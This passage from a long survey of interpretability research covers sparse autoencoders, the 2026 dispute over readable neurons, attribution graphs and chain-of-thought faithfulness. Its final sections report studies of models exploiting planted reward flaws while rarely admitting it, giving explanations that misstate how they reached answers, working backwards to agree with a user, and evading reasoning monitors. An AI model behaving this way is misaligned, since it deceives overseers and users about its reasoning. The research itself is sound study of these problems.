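Adebayo and colleagues had tested heat maps by scrambling a network's weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same test to autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. In some versions they also randomized the embeddings, the lists of numbers that initially represent each token. They then trained autoencoders on the activations of both the original and the randomized models.

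For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 random features. It then used each description to judge whether the tokens highlighted in a text were the ones that activated the feature. In many settings, particularly in the larger models, the scores for random and trained networks were similar. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model new random numbers every time a token appeared, even if the token was repeated, and the scores fell almost to chance.

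This result is less damaging to autoencoders than it sounds. Words are rare and distinct, and a random network largely preserves the differences between them. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that activates only for the word "span", and "the word 'span'" describes that feature accurately. Most features in the random models responded to only one or a few tokens, while features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties.

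Bricken and colleagues had run a similar control on their one-layer model. They also found features for single words in the random version, but could make little sense of the others. Heap and colleagues' result shows that a high average score for descriptions does not alone guarantee that an autoencoder has found learned features. They do not claim that autoencoders fail to find such features. Interventions such as those on the code-error feature avoid the problem, since a network with random weights produces no sensible output to change.

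### What the reconstructions leave out

An autoencoder's reconstruction of a layer's activations should be accurate enough to replace them. Bricken and colleagues tested this by replacing the activations of the layer's 512 neurons with a reconstruction from 4,096 features and measuring how much worse the model predicted text. They compared this with the effect of setting all the activations to zero. The reconstruction preserved 79% of the layer's benefit. If zeroing the activations raised the loss from 3 to 4, for instance, using the reconstruction would raise it to 3.21.

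An autoencoder with 131,072 features recovered 94.5%. That is 256 features for every neuron, so the better reconstruction leaves many more features to interpret. Bricken and colleagues expect each further gain to require more and more features, because the remaining ones are rarer.

The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations of one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues think they may have found only a small fraction of that layer's features, and that finding all the features in every layer by the same method would take much more computing power than training the model did. The loss formula is only a proxy for interpretability, which is their goal. They also have no principled way to tell when they have found every feature, or whether they have chosen the right tradeoff between accuracy and a small number of active features.

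### The test at Google DeepMind

The case for autoencoders would be stronger if they helped with a practical task. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used them to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that were missing from the training examples. Autoencoder features did worse than linear probes, which compute a single weighted sum of the activations and need much less computation. This happened even though a detector that relies on a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data, and so should cope better with unfamiliar prompts. The team decided to give basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

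*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested sparse autoencoders on a wide range of classification tasks. They beat simpler methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods did not consistently improve results.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the DeepMind test did not measure what it was supposed to. He argued that even a perfect list of a model's features might not produce a better detector, because the test also assumes that detectors work better on new data when they use only a few sensible concepts. Another participant in the same discussion pointed out that the features are computed from the activations and lose some information, which puts a detector built on them at a disadvantage. The model's concept of harm might also differ slightly from that of the people who labelled the prompts. An autoencoder that found the model's concept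 exactly would then do worse than a probe trained on the labels.

One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the size of the gap still suggested the autoencoders had not found the right concepts, and that this test was only one reason for the decision. Other practical applications had also failed, and the few successes seemed contrived. The researcher argued that if autoencoders were as good as people had hoped, it should not be so hard to find uses for them.

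The results are a good reason to use a probe when someone knows what to look for and has labelled examples, but they are weaker evidence about whether the features an autoencoder finds are real.

### Finding concepts nobody was looking for

A probe can only find a concept that someone has thought of in advance. Templeton and colleagues give the example of a network trained on the board game Othello. Researchers first looked for features that meant "there is a black piece here" or "there is a white piece here", but the network represented whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. An autoencoder doesn't require researchers to choose the concept first, though it may still miss it. A later attempt with an autoencoder on an Othello network found only 9 of 180 expected features of the board.

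In a second example, Claude 3 Sonnet was asked to forget a word and replied that it had, which is impossible for a transformer while the word is still in the text. Among the features active just before the answer, Templeton and colleagues noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they set it to twice its maximum activation, the model gave the word and explained that it could not forget it. They say they might not have thought to look for such a feature.

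The DeepMind researcher agreed that most of the interesting uses of autoencoders were in discovery and suggesting hypotheses. They may not be the best tool even for this. Marks mentions an auditing exercise in which searching the model's training data by meaning also worked well. He still thinks a rough, incomplete account of a model can be useful, and treats autoencoders as a sophisticated way of grouping activations. On that view, their dependence on random seeds matters much less than it does for someone who wants a complete list of features.

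### Other ways to divide up a network

An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network, but not how a layer turns one set of features into the next. A newer method, the transcoder, is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, again using only a few active features at a time, so researchers can follow the connections between features through the layer. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) also found transcoder features easier to interpret than those of sparse autoencoders. Cross-layer transcoders, which can contribute to the outputs of several later layers, help with features that are spread over more than one layer, and they underlie the attribution graphs discussed in a later section. But a transcoder only has to match the layer's outputs, so it may compute them by different steps from those the layer uses.

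In cases like the clock, researchers can treat the whole circle as one multi-dimensional feature whose value is a position on it. They then no longer have to choose between features at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock and features at 2, 6 and 10. Paulo and Belrose suggest that autoencoders with different seeds may divide such multi-dimensional features differently. Templeton and colleagues also consider such features quite plausible, but they are hard to find without knowing their shape in advance.

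Parameter decomposition divides a network's weights, rather than its activations, into components. These should add up to the original weights and be as simple as possible, with only a few needed at a time. The small network that measures the distance between *a* and *b* can be split into one component with the first neuron's weights and another with the second's. Removing the second component doesn't change the output when *a* is 7 and *b* is 3, and removing the first doesn't change it when *a* is 3 and *b* is 7.

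The components must add up to the network's real weights, so they describe the network itself. This avoids the main worry raised by the random transformers, that an autoencoder's features may partly reflect patterns in the text. The early tests, in 2025, used toy models whose correct decomposition was already known, and a large language model has far more weights to decompose.

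## The 2026 dispute over whether single neurons can be read

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders largely because single neurons seemed to be the wrong units for explaining a network. The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an old image classifier, that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that the network had more concepts to represent than neurons, so it used the same neurons for unrelated concepts wherever these didn't interfere. If that is right, what a neuron responds to reveals very little about its function, and researchers have to separate the concepts before they can study the network.

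Early interpretability scores for neurons in language models were also low. In 2023, OpenAI used an automated system to describe neurons and found about 1.7% of them interpretable, even by its most generous measure. In Anthropic's study of a one-layer model the same year, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14.

Nick Cammarata started the OpenAI project and now works at the AI company Goodfire. In October 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and much of the field had misread the evidence, and that researchers can study neurons directly. The long dispute that followed mixes three claims: that most neurons have a short description, that these descriptions predict what the neurons and the model will do, and that people can understand a whole network this way. There is now a fair amount of evidence for short descriptions, some for their predictive value, and very little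 that anyone understands a large model as a whole.

### Cats, cars and a V shape

According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. The neuron would then detect one feature rather than two unrelated ones. But almost any two things share some feature, so this kind of explanation needs a further test. One could draw V shapes that belong to neither a cat nor a car and see whether the neuron responds, much as researchers tested the curve detectors with artificial curves.

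Cammarata also rejects an example that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, which introduced the idea of superposition in image networks. A car feature seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs, and they thought the network was storing it there for later neurons to read. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons. He never saw another circuit like it and knows of nobody who has published one.

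He proposes what he calls recursive generalization instead of arbitrary packing. During training, a neuron extends from what it already detects to something related, and from there to something else. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily think its responses were unrelated.

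This idea could become too flexible as well, because a long enough chain of associations will connect any two concepts. But unlike arbitrary packing, it predicts that each new response a neuron gains during training should be close to one it already has. Cammarata reports that this has held everywhere he has looked. When he retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture and followed the least legible neurons he could find, their responses had also spread to neighbouring concepts.

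His most striking result comes from a different retraining of InceptionV1. Almost none of the original network's last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to architectural problems that overloaded the later layers, and to weak tools that made those layers look worse. He kept the model size and the training data the same, but added architectural changes developed since the original to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99–100% of the last-layer neurons are now easy to interpret.

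Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, a fairly direct test of the old explanation that networks combine unrelated concepts when they run out of neurons. If that explanation is right, the small versions should contain more such combinations. He found that the small versions' neurons covered broader concepts instead. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one has several neurons for specific kinds.

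One weakness is that "easy to interpret" is a judgement, though the clicking and description tasks that Colin and colleagues gave to people could be used to check it. There is also contrary evidence from another image classifier, AlexNet. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares its neurons with principal components, the perpendicular directions along which a layer's activations vary most, and reports that neuron-based explanations are both less complete and harder to understand. This needn't contradict Cammarata's result, since he accepts that InceptionV1's original architecture produces messy deep layers, but it does suggest that whether single neurons can be read depends on the network.

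### Poles and thresholds

Cammarata's main figure for language models concerns "poles" rather than neurons. In many recent language models, a neuron's activation is the product of two weighted sums, one of which first passes through a function called SiLU:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the residual stream at one position, and g and u are two lists of weights. SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU, so the first factor acts as a gate, with a value near zero when g · x is very negative. If g · x is 3, SiLU gives about 2.86. The activation is then about 5.7 if u · x is 2, and about −5.7 if u · x is −2. The neuron multiplies its activation by a third list of weights, w, and adds the result to the residual stream. Positive and negative activations therefore push the residual stream in opposite directions, and each sign counts as one pole.

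In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

Counting poles makes neurons look more interpretable than counting whole neurons does. For example, a neuron that responds to French text when positive and to tax law when negative has two unrelated roles, but it counts as two poles with one main role each. Counting this way is reasonable because opposite signs have opposite effects on the model. Still, if the 10% of poles without one main role were scattered at random, only 81% of neurons would have one main role at each pole.

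The figure also depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also activates, more weakly, on stories about other voyages and steam engines. Suppose its activation is 9 for the *Titanic*, 3 for other voyages and 1 for steam engines. A threshold of 5 would count only the *Titanic*, while a threshold of 0.5 would count all three subjects, which some people would call one meaning with two related uses and others would call three meanings. Researchers can also set the threshold as a percentile of all activations or as a fraction of the strongest one, and the two methods can give different answers.

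Crude tools can also make a neuron look less interpretable than it is. One tool marked some of the *Titanic* neuron's activations as unrelated because it used only the preceding words, when often the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat". In the small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, the share without arbitrary mixtures was about 97%, counting only strong activations. He included an overall number partly because early reviewers felt lost without one, and he advises readers not to rely on it too heavily.

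The models, the tools and the definition of success all changed between the 1.7% result and the 90% result, so the two figures are not on the same scale. We can't determine from the figures alone how much each change contributed to the increase.

### Testing the descriptions

A more detailed companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP layers consists of many small networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

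The researchers first asked how many activations the model needs. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss had been 2, it would have risen to about 2.06, and the typical probability of the correct next token would have fallen from 13.5% to 12.8%. The zeroed activations change with every token, so this doesn't mean the model could do without 92.2% of its neurons.

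This result partly answers the old objection that explanations work poorly for a neuron's weaker activations. In image experiments by Zimmermann and colleagues, people could predict a unit's response to extreme examples but did much worse on slightly less extreme ones. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. If weaker activations hardly affect the model's output, an explanation can leave most of them out. But an average can hide rare failures, since a rise of 0.06 could mean a small loss of accuracy on every token or a rise of 6 on one token in a hundred.

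Next, Tigges and colleagues grouped each neuron's strong activations by function into "modes", based on which earlier neurons caused the activations and how they affected later neurons. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron mainly concerns Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are polysemantic. They also treat similarity among the texts that activate a neuron as secondary, so a neuron that an earlier study would have called polysemantic could count as having a single function here.

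AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage. But the comparison passages were random text, so even a vague description such as "American states" could score well for the Colorado neuron. Passages about Utah would be a harder test.

In the stricter simulation test, a model used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token, and the researchers measured how much of the damage from ablating the neuron these predictions could repair. Where activations were high, the predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage. For example, if ablating a neuron raised the loss by 0.10 and the best possible simulation could undo 0.08 of this, a score of 73% would mean undoing about 0.058. This result is better evidence than a high detection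 score because it connects the description to the behavior of the model being studied. But it concerns one neuron at a time, and errors could accumulate if researchers replaced thousands of neurons with simulations.

The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This shows that the descriptions capture something that activates the neurons, but such text is only limited evidence of how the neurons respond to ordinary text.

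### What a neuron adds to the residual stream

Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer, so evidence from other organisations is especially useful. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI discussed buying or working with Goodfire, and Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on a question about password-cracking software and on another about the Gospels. By the usual test it would be polysemantic. But in both cases it helps the model produce "John", first for the program John the Ripper and then for the author of the fourth Gospel. An existing automated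 description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

Shone and Dunlap tested three objections to explaining models by their neurons:

- **Neurons respond to unrelated inputs.** In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.
- **Layers may represent the same concept differently.** When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them.
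- **Facts are spread over many neurons.** They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

The 1% figure shows that a single activation is rarely ambiguous, which may be enough for someone who wants to explain one particular answer. It does not show that 99% of neurons have one meaning, because a neuron could contribute "John" in one sentence and something unrelated in the next without ever contributing both at once.

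The result about facts also supports part of the old view. The neurons may all be readable, but a researcher who reads one will seldom learn how to remove a fact, because other neurons can also supply it.

### Where superposition could remain

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents only two features, along the perpendicular directions (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). The first neuron is active for both features, so it is polysemantic, even though the layer has no more features than neurons. A researcher could separate the features perfectly by measuring along those two directions. Evidence against superposition in a network would therefore not be enough to show that each neuron has one meaning.

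Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in a transformer's residual stream but not in its MLP neurons, at least in well-trained models that use most of their capacity. The residual stream needs much more compression. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 459,000 neurons in 32 layers all add their outputs to the same 4,096 numbers at each position.

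Linsefors also thinks that there would be too much noise if the neurons were in superposition as well. In the earlier example of three features stored in two numbers, two features present together came out at half strength. Neurons in superposition would calculate with such errors and add their own. A network could use some of its capacity to correct the errors, but this would probably not be worthwhile. Linsefors cites a parameter decomposition method called VPD as further evidence. It found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there were neurons, whereas one would expect more if the neurons were doing many extra jobs.

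If Linsefors is right, single neurons can be readable and sparse autoencoders can still be useful. Researchers could study an MLP layer one neuron at a time, but they would still need some way to separate the overlapping features in the residual stream, from which every neuron takes its input.

### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers had used neurons to trace computations before Cammarata's essay. In November 2025, the research organisation Transluce released work that later appeared in a new version as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers looked for the smallest group of neurons that made Llama 3.1 8B choose the right form of a verb, such as "are" after "The parents".

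They measured the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb forms. Say this difference is 5 in the full model and 1 when all the neurons are fixed at their average activations. If only the circuit operates normally and the difference is 4.8, its faithfulness is

(4.8 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.95

The researchers then did the reverse and fixed only the circuit at its averages. If the difference falls to 1.2, the result is (1.2 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.05. They call this number completeness. A perfect circuit scores 0, because nothing outside it can perform the task. Completeness exposes the mistake in the earlier example, where parts A and B each copy the input. A alone would get a perfect faithfulness score of 1, but its completeness score would also be 1, because B still produces the output without it.

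About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both measures, making the circuits as small as those built from sparse autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues think earlier comparisons were biased against neurons for two reasons. First, researchers had used the output of the whole MLP layer, which already mixes the contributions of all its neurons. Switching to the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, earlier studies had mostly ranked the parts of the network by integrated gradients, which can be noisy in deep models. Using a method called RelP instead closed the remaining gap. RelP holds the nonlinear parts of the network fixed at their values for the current input, then calculates a single gradient.

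A list of neurons still doesn't show how they work together. When the researchers also selected connections, starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness.

They then asked an instruction-tuned version of the model to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method found 257 important neurons. They picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including groups for Dallas, Texas and saying a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. Changing any group except the one for the word "state" altered the model's first choice in ways that fitted the descriptions.

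One neuron had a consistent effect across 50 such questions. In most cases, changing its activation could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital. This is good evidence that a short description of a neuron can predict the effect of an intervention. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons partly because their descriptions made sense, so the finding may not apply to the other 234 neurons in the Dallas circuit. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

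### More neurons in larger models

A study of 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters suggests that this problem grows with scale. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) took the 2.9% rise in loss from Goodfire's paper as a limit and measured how many neurons other models must keep on each token to stay within it. The table shows the dense model families, which have no experts.

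| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed fell in every family as models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the largest Gemma model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose steeply. Part of the rise may come from setting the limit as a percentage of the loss. Larger models usually start with a lower loss, and 2.9% of a loss of 2 allows less absolute damage than 2.9% of a loss of 3.

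The study also reports that the figure of 92.2% excludes a "shared expert" that runs on every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. If its neurons are included, their procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together would reduce this to 12%.

Neurons in experts may also look more selective than they are, because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. It is unclear whether this result holds for the model Goodfire tested, where the router's choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

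The neurons may still have short descriptions. A researcher can reuse a neuron's description every time it is active, so 286,000 active neurons don't require 286,000 new explanations per token. But a complete account of even one prediction would have to cover all of the active neurons, which would make it very long. The verb circuits were much smaller because they had to explain only the choice between two forms of a verb, not everything that affects the next token.

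### From readable neurons to an understood network

The essay's sharpest critics focused mostly on what it implies about whole models. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that the post was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who led the study of the clock network, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

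Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Most neurons in the clock network followed a simple formula, but someone could know all the formulas and still not realise that the network was doing addition. The explanation came from seeing how the frequencies combined to give the right answer the highest score. A large language model has far more neurons, and for most of what it does, nobody knows an algorithm to compare them with.

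Cammarata accepts some of this. He told MIT Technology Review that his news was not a full solution and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. Potts called the essay a hunch, which seems too harsh for the claim about individual neurons, especially after the tests that came out in November, but fair for any claim about whole networks.

Another objection concerns the texts used in the tests. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that people wanted to understand networks largely because they behave unexpectedly in new situations. Descriptions that work on familiar text may fail there. The post recommends tests on nonsense, attempts to get round a model's safety training, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes a useful minimum standard, that an explanation should help someone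 predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt would.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single neurons to detect harmful text. They chose the neurons by their descriptions, the passages that activated them and what they added to the output. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Google DeepMind had similarly found that sparse autoencoders performed worse than trained probes.

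Neurons did better when there was no data to train a classifier on. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning helped an auditor find behaviours that the fine-tuning had hidden in a model. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the forgetting methods they tested seemed to have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it, and examining the neurons helped show how.

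## How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and how it says it does

Attribution graphs are meant to show how the features in a language model combine to produce its answer to one prompt. Anthropic published two papers about them in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) developed the method on an 18-layer model, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

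### Building a graph for one prompt

The researchers first build a more readable stand-in for the model, called the replacement model. They train a cross-layer transcoder to predict the outputs of the MLP layers from a small number of active features, then put it in place of those layers and leave the attention layers unchanged. The largest replacement built for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original only about half the time.

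That isn't accurate enough to explain a particular answer, so the researchers correct the replacement separately for each prompt. They run the original model and record the difference between the transcoder's output and the real one at every layer and position. If a layer outputs 5 and the features account for 4.2, the remaining 0.8 becomes an "error term", which they add back. They also reuse the attention patterns from the original run, which determine how much each position takes from the others.

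The error terms guarantee that the corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original model, whether or not the features are right. The remainder ε plays the same role in Steerling-8B, the language model with named concepts.

With attention fixed, one feature affects another only through a weighted sum, so the researchers can calculate the strength of each link. Suppose a feature for "the sum ends in 5" has three inputs. The first is a feature with an activation of 2 and a link weight of 1.5, so it contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3. Another feature contributes 0.1 and an error term contributes 0.4, for a total of 3.5. The graph contains all such links, from the prompt's tokens through the active features and error terms to the possible next tokens.

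Even a short prompt produces too many links to read, so the researchers prune the graph of parts with little influence on the output, such as the link that contributes 0.1. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and keeps about 80% of the behaviour that the full graph explains. The researchers then manually group features with similar roles.

The graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in that model and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

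### Two paths to 95

Claude 3.5 Haiku answered the prompt "calc: 36+59=" with 95, without writing any intermediate steps. The graph shows two main paths. On one, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. On the other, features for numbers that end in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits. This feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table and activates a feature for sums that end in 5.

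Neither path is enough alone, because many numbers are near 92 and many end in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. This account suggests that wrong answers should often have the right last digit but be off by ten. For example, if the rough estimate had been 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85.

The feature for 6 and 9 also activates on text that contains no sum, for example when the model predicts the year of a journal article from its volume number. The model therefore has a general component for last digits and hasn't simply memorised "36+59=95". This is some evidence against Elton's view that networks don't extract rules, although the path that estimates the size of the sum is closer to the interpolation he described.

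Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a different account of addition in three other language models. They found that these models represent numbers on a helix, which combines a line for size with circles for remainders, and add them with an algorithm like the clock network's. The two accounts may be compatible. A circle that repeats every ten numbers also represents last digits, and a transcoder might divide it into separate features for "ends in 5" and "ends in 6".

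The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The graph shows no such carrying. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* attributes the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but it learned to do addition with whatever internal steps helped it predict the next token.

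Carrying the one describes the model's input-output behaviour well, because it gives the right sum for any two numbers, but it doesn't explain how the model computes that sum. Someone who believed it did would also expect the wrong mistakes, such as forgetting to carry.

### What the graphs leave out

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried, and the published cases come from those successes. Even in those cases, the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's blog post about the two papers, adds that a person needs several hours to work through a prompt of a few dozen words.

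Error terms are one reason for failure. In the example above, the 0.4 is whatever the features missed, so nobody can say what it represents. If many important paths begin at error terms, the graph shows where an influence enters but not where it came from. A step such as carrying could be hidden in an error term, though the visible paths account for the answer without it.

The method also takes the attention patterns as given. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats the word "Aunt", a model will probably predict "Sally". The graph can show that "Sally" came from the earlier mention, but not why the model attended to that mention rather than to another name, which is most of the task for this prompt. Multiple-choice questions can have the same problem, because much of the task may be attending to the right option.

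Interventions on the original model reduce the worry that the transcoder takes different steps from the layers it replaces, but they test only the links researchers chose to check. Each graph also explains only one prompt, so a graph for 36+59 doesn't show what the model would do with 3,600+5,900.

### Elton's self-explaining AI

If inspecting a network takes hours and often fails, asking the network for its reasons would be much easier. Elton proposed something like this in 2020. He compared it to trust between people, who can't inspect each other's brains but often accept each other's explanations. That works only if we believe that the other person isn't deceiving us and that the explanation matches how they reached the decision.

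Elton's example was a network that classifies lung nodules as cancerous or not. Two research groups had built such networks with a second output, which scored visual attributes such as roundness and texture. Both groups said the attributes explained the diagnosis because the two outputs branched off from the same layer. Elton objected that neither group had shown the attributes had anything to do with the diagnosis.

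He proposed measuring the connection with mutual information, which is zero when two quantities are independent and grows as knowing one reveals more about the other:

MI(X, Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Unlike an ordinary correlation, it also detects relationships that are not straight lines. If L₁, L₂ and so on are the activations in the last shared layer, D is the diagnosis and Aⱼ is an attribute, the relatedness of the attribute to the diagnosis is

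R(Aⱼ) = Σᵢ MI(Lᵢ, D) × MI(Lᵢ, Aⱼ)

An activation adds to the score only if it is informative about both outputs.

Suppose two activations, L₁ and L₂, are each 0 or 1 equally often. The diagnosis copies L₁, and the attribute copies L₂. If the activations are independent, each is informative about only one output, so R = 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, with information measured in bits. This low score is correct because the explanation is unrelated to the diagnosis. But if L₁ and L₂ always agree in the data, each is fully informative about both outputs, and R = 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2. The diagnosis still ignores L₂, so changing L₂ would change the explanation but not the diagnosis.

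A high score therefore shows only that the explanation and the decision vary together, not that one explains the other. Elton partly acknowledges this in a footnote that warns against reading the measure as a flow of information through the network. Claude's claim that it carried the one would also score high, because the claim and the answer both depend on the same two numbers. Researchers have to intervene on the network to find out whether an explanation describes how the answer was produced or only varies with it.

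Elton also suggested training a separate model to predict the diagnosis from the attributes alone. If this model did worse than the original network, the network must be using something the explanation leaves out. A third option was to have a separate program, ideally with access to the whole network, derive the explanation automatically.

The system should also report how uncertain it is about both the decision and the explanation. One method that takes little compute is to switch off random neurons, run the network several times and see how much the results vary. A warning light should also come on when an input lies outside the range of the training data. Elton's illustration used the convex hull of the training examples, after reducing the number of dimensions. Given what Balestriero and colleagues found about convex hulls, the light could be on almost always or almost never, depending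 on how many dimensions its designers keep.

### Reasoning with planted hints

Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, come close to Elton's idea of a system that gives both a decision and an explanation. Unlike Claude, which explained its addition after doing it, a reasoning model can use what it has written to work out the rest of the problem.

Researchers can test whether written reasoning reveals what influenced an answer only if they know the influence in advance. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had probably caused the change, and the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. The score is the share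 of these changed answers for which it did, so if the hint changes 40 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 10 cases, the score is 25%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25% on average and DeepSeek R1 39%. The researchers also trained models in settings where a planted flaw let them get a high reward for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in over 99% of cases, but in most of the settings they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

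Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, compared reasoning models with ordinary ones. R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, and an ordinary DeepSeek model did so 7% of the time. The difference between R1's two scores suggests that the result depends heavily on the hint and on what counts as mentioning it. According to both studies, a missing mention is weak evidence that something had no influence.

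An attribution graph can sometimes show what happened instead. In one case from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and said that they had got 4 by hand. Claude wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 = 4. The graph showed that the 0.8 came from the user's answer. The model had worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to find a cosine that would fit. (In radians the cosine is about 0.755, so the right answer is 3.)

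These tests use hints that a model can follow without much thought. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that written reasoning is more revealing when a task is too hard for the model to do internally, because the model then has to write down intermediate steps that a reader can follow. Written reasoning is therefore worth monitoring for complicated misbehaviour, even if it often omits simple influences, but only as long as the model needs to write out those steps.

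### Testing introspection

Claude's account of its addition is wrong, but *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports evidence that models can sometimes introspect on their internal states. In that paper, published in October 2025 on Anthropic's interpretability research website, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Jack Lindsey used a method called concept injection to create an internal state whose content he knew.

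He found a direction for a concept, for instance by subtracting the average activations for other words from those for "bread". He then added this direction to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. It never reported an injected thought in 100 runs without an injection.

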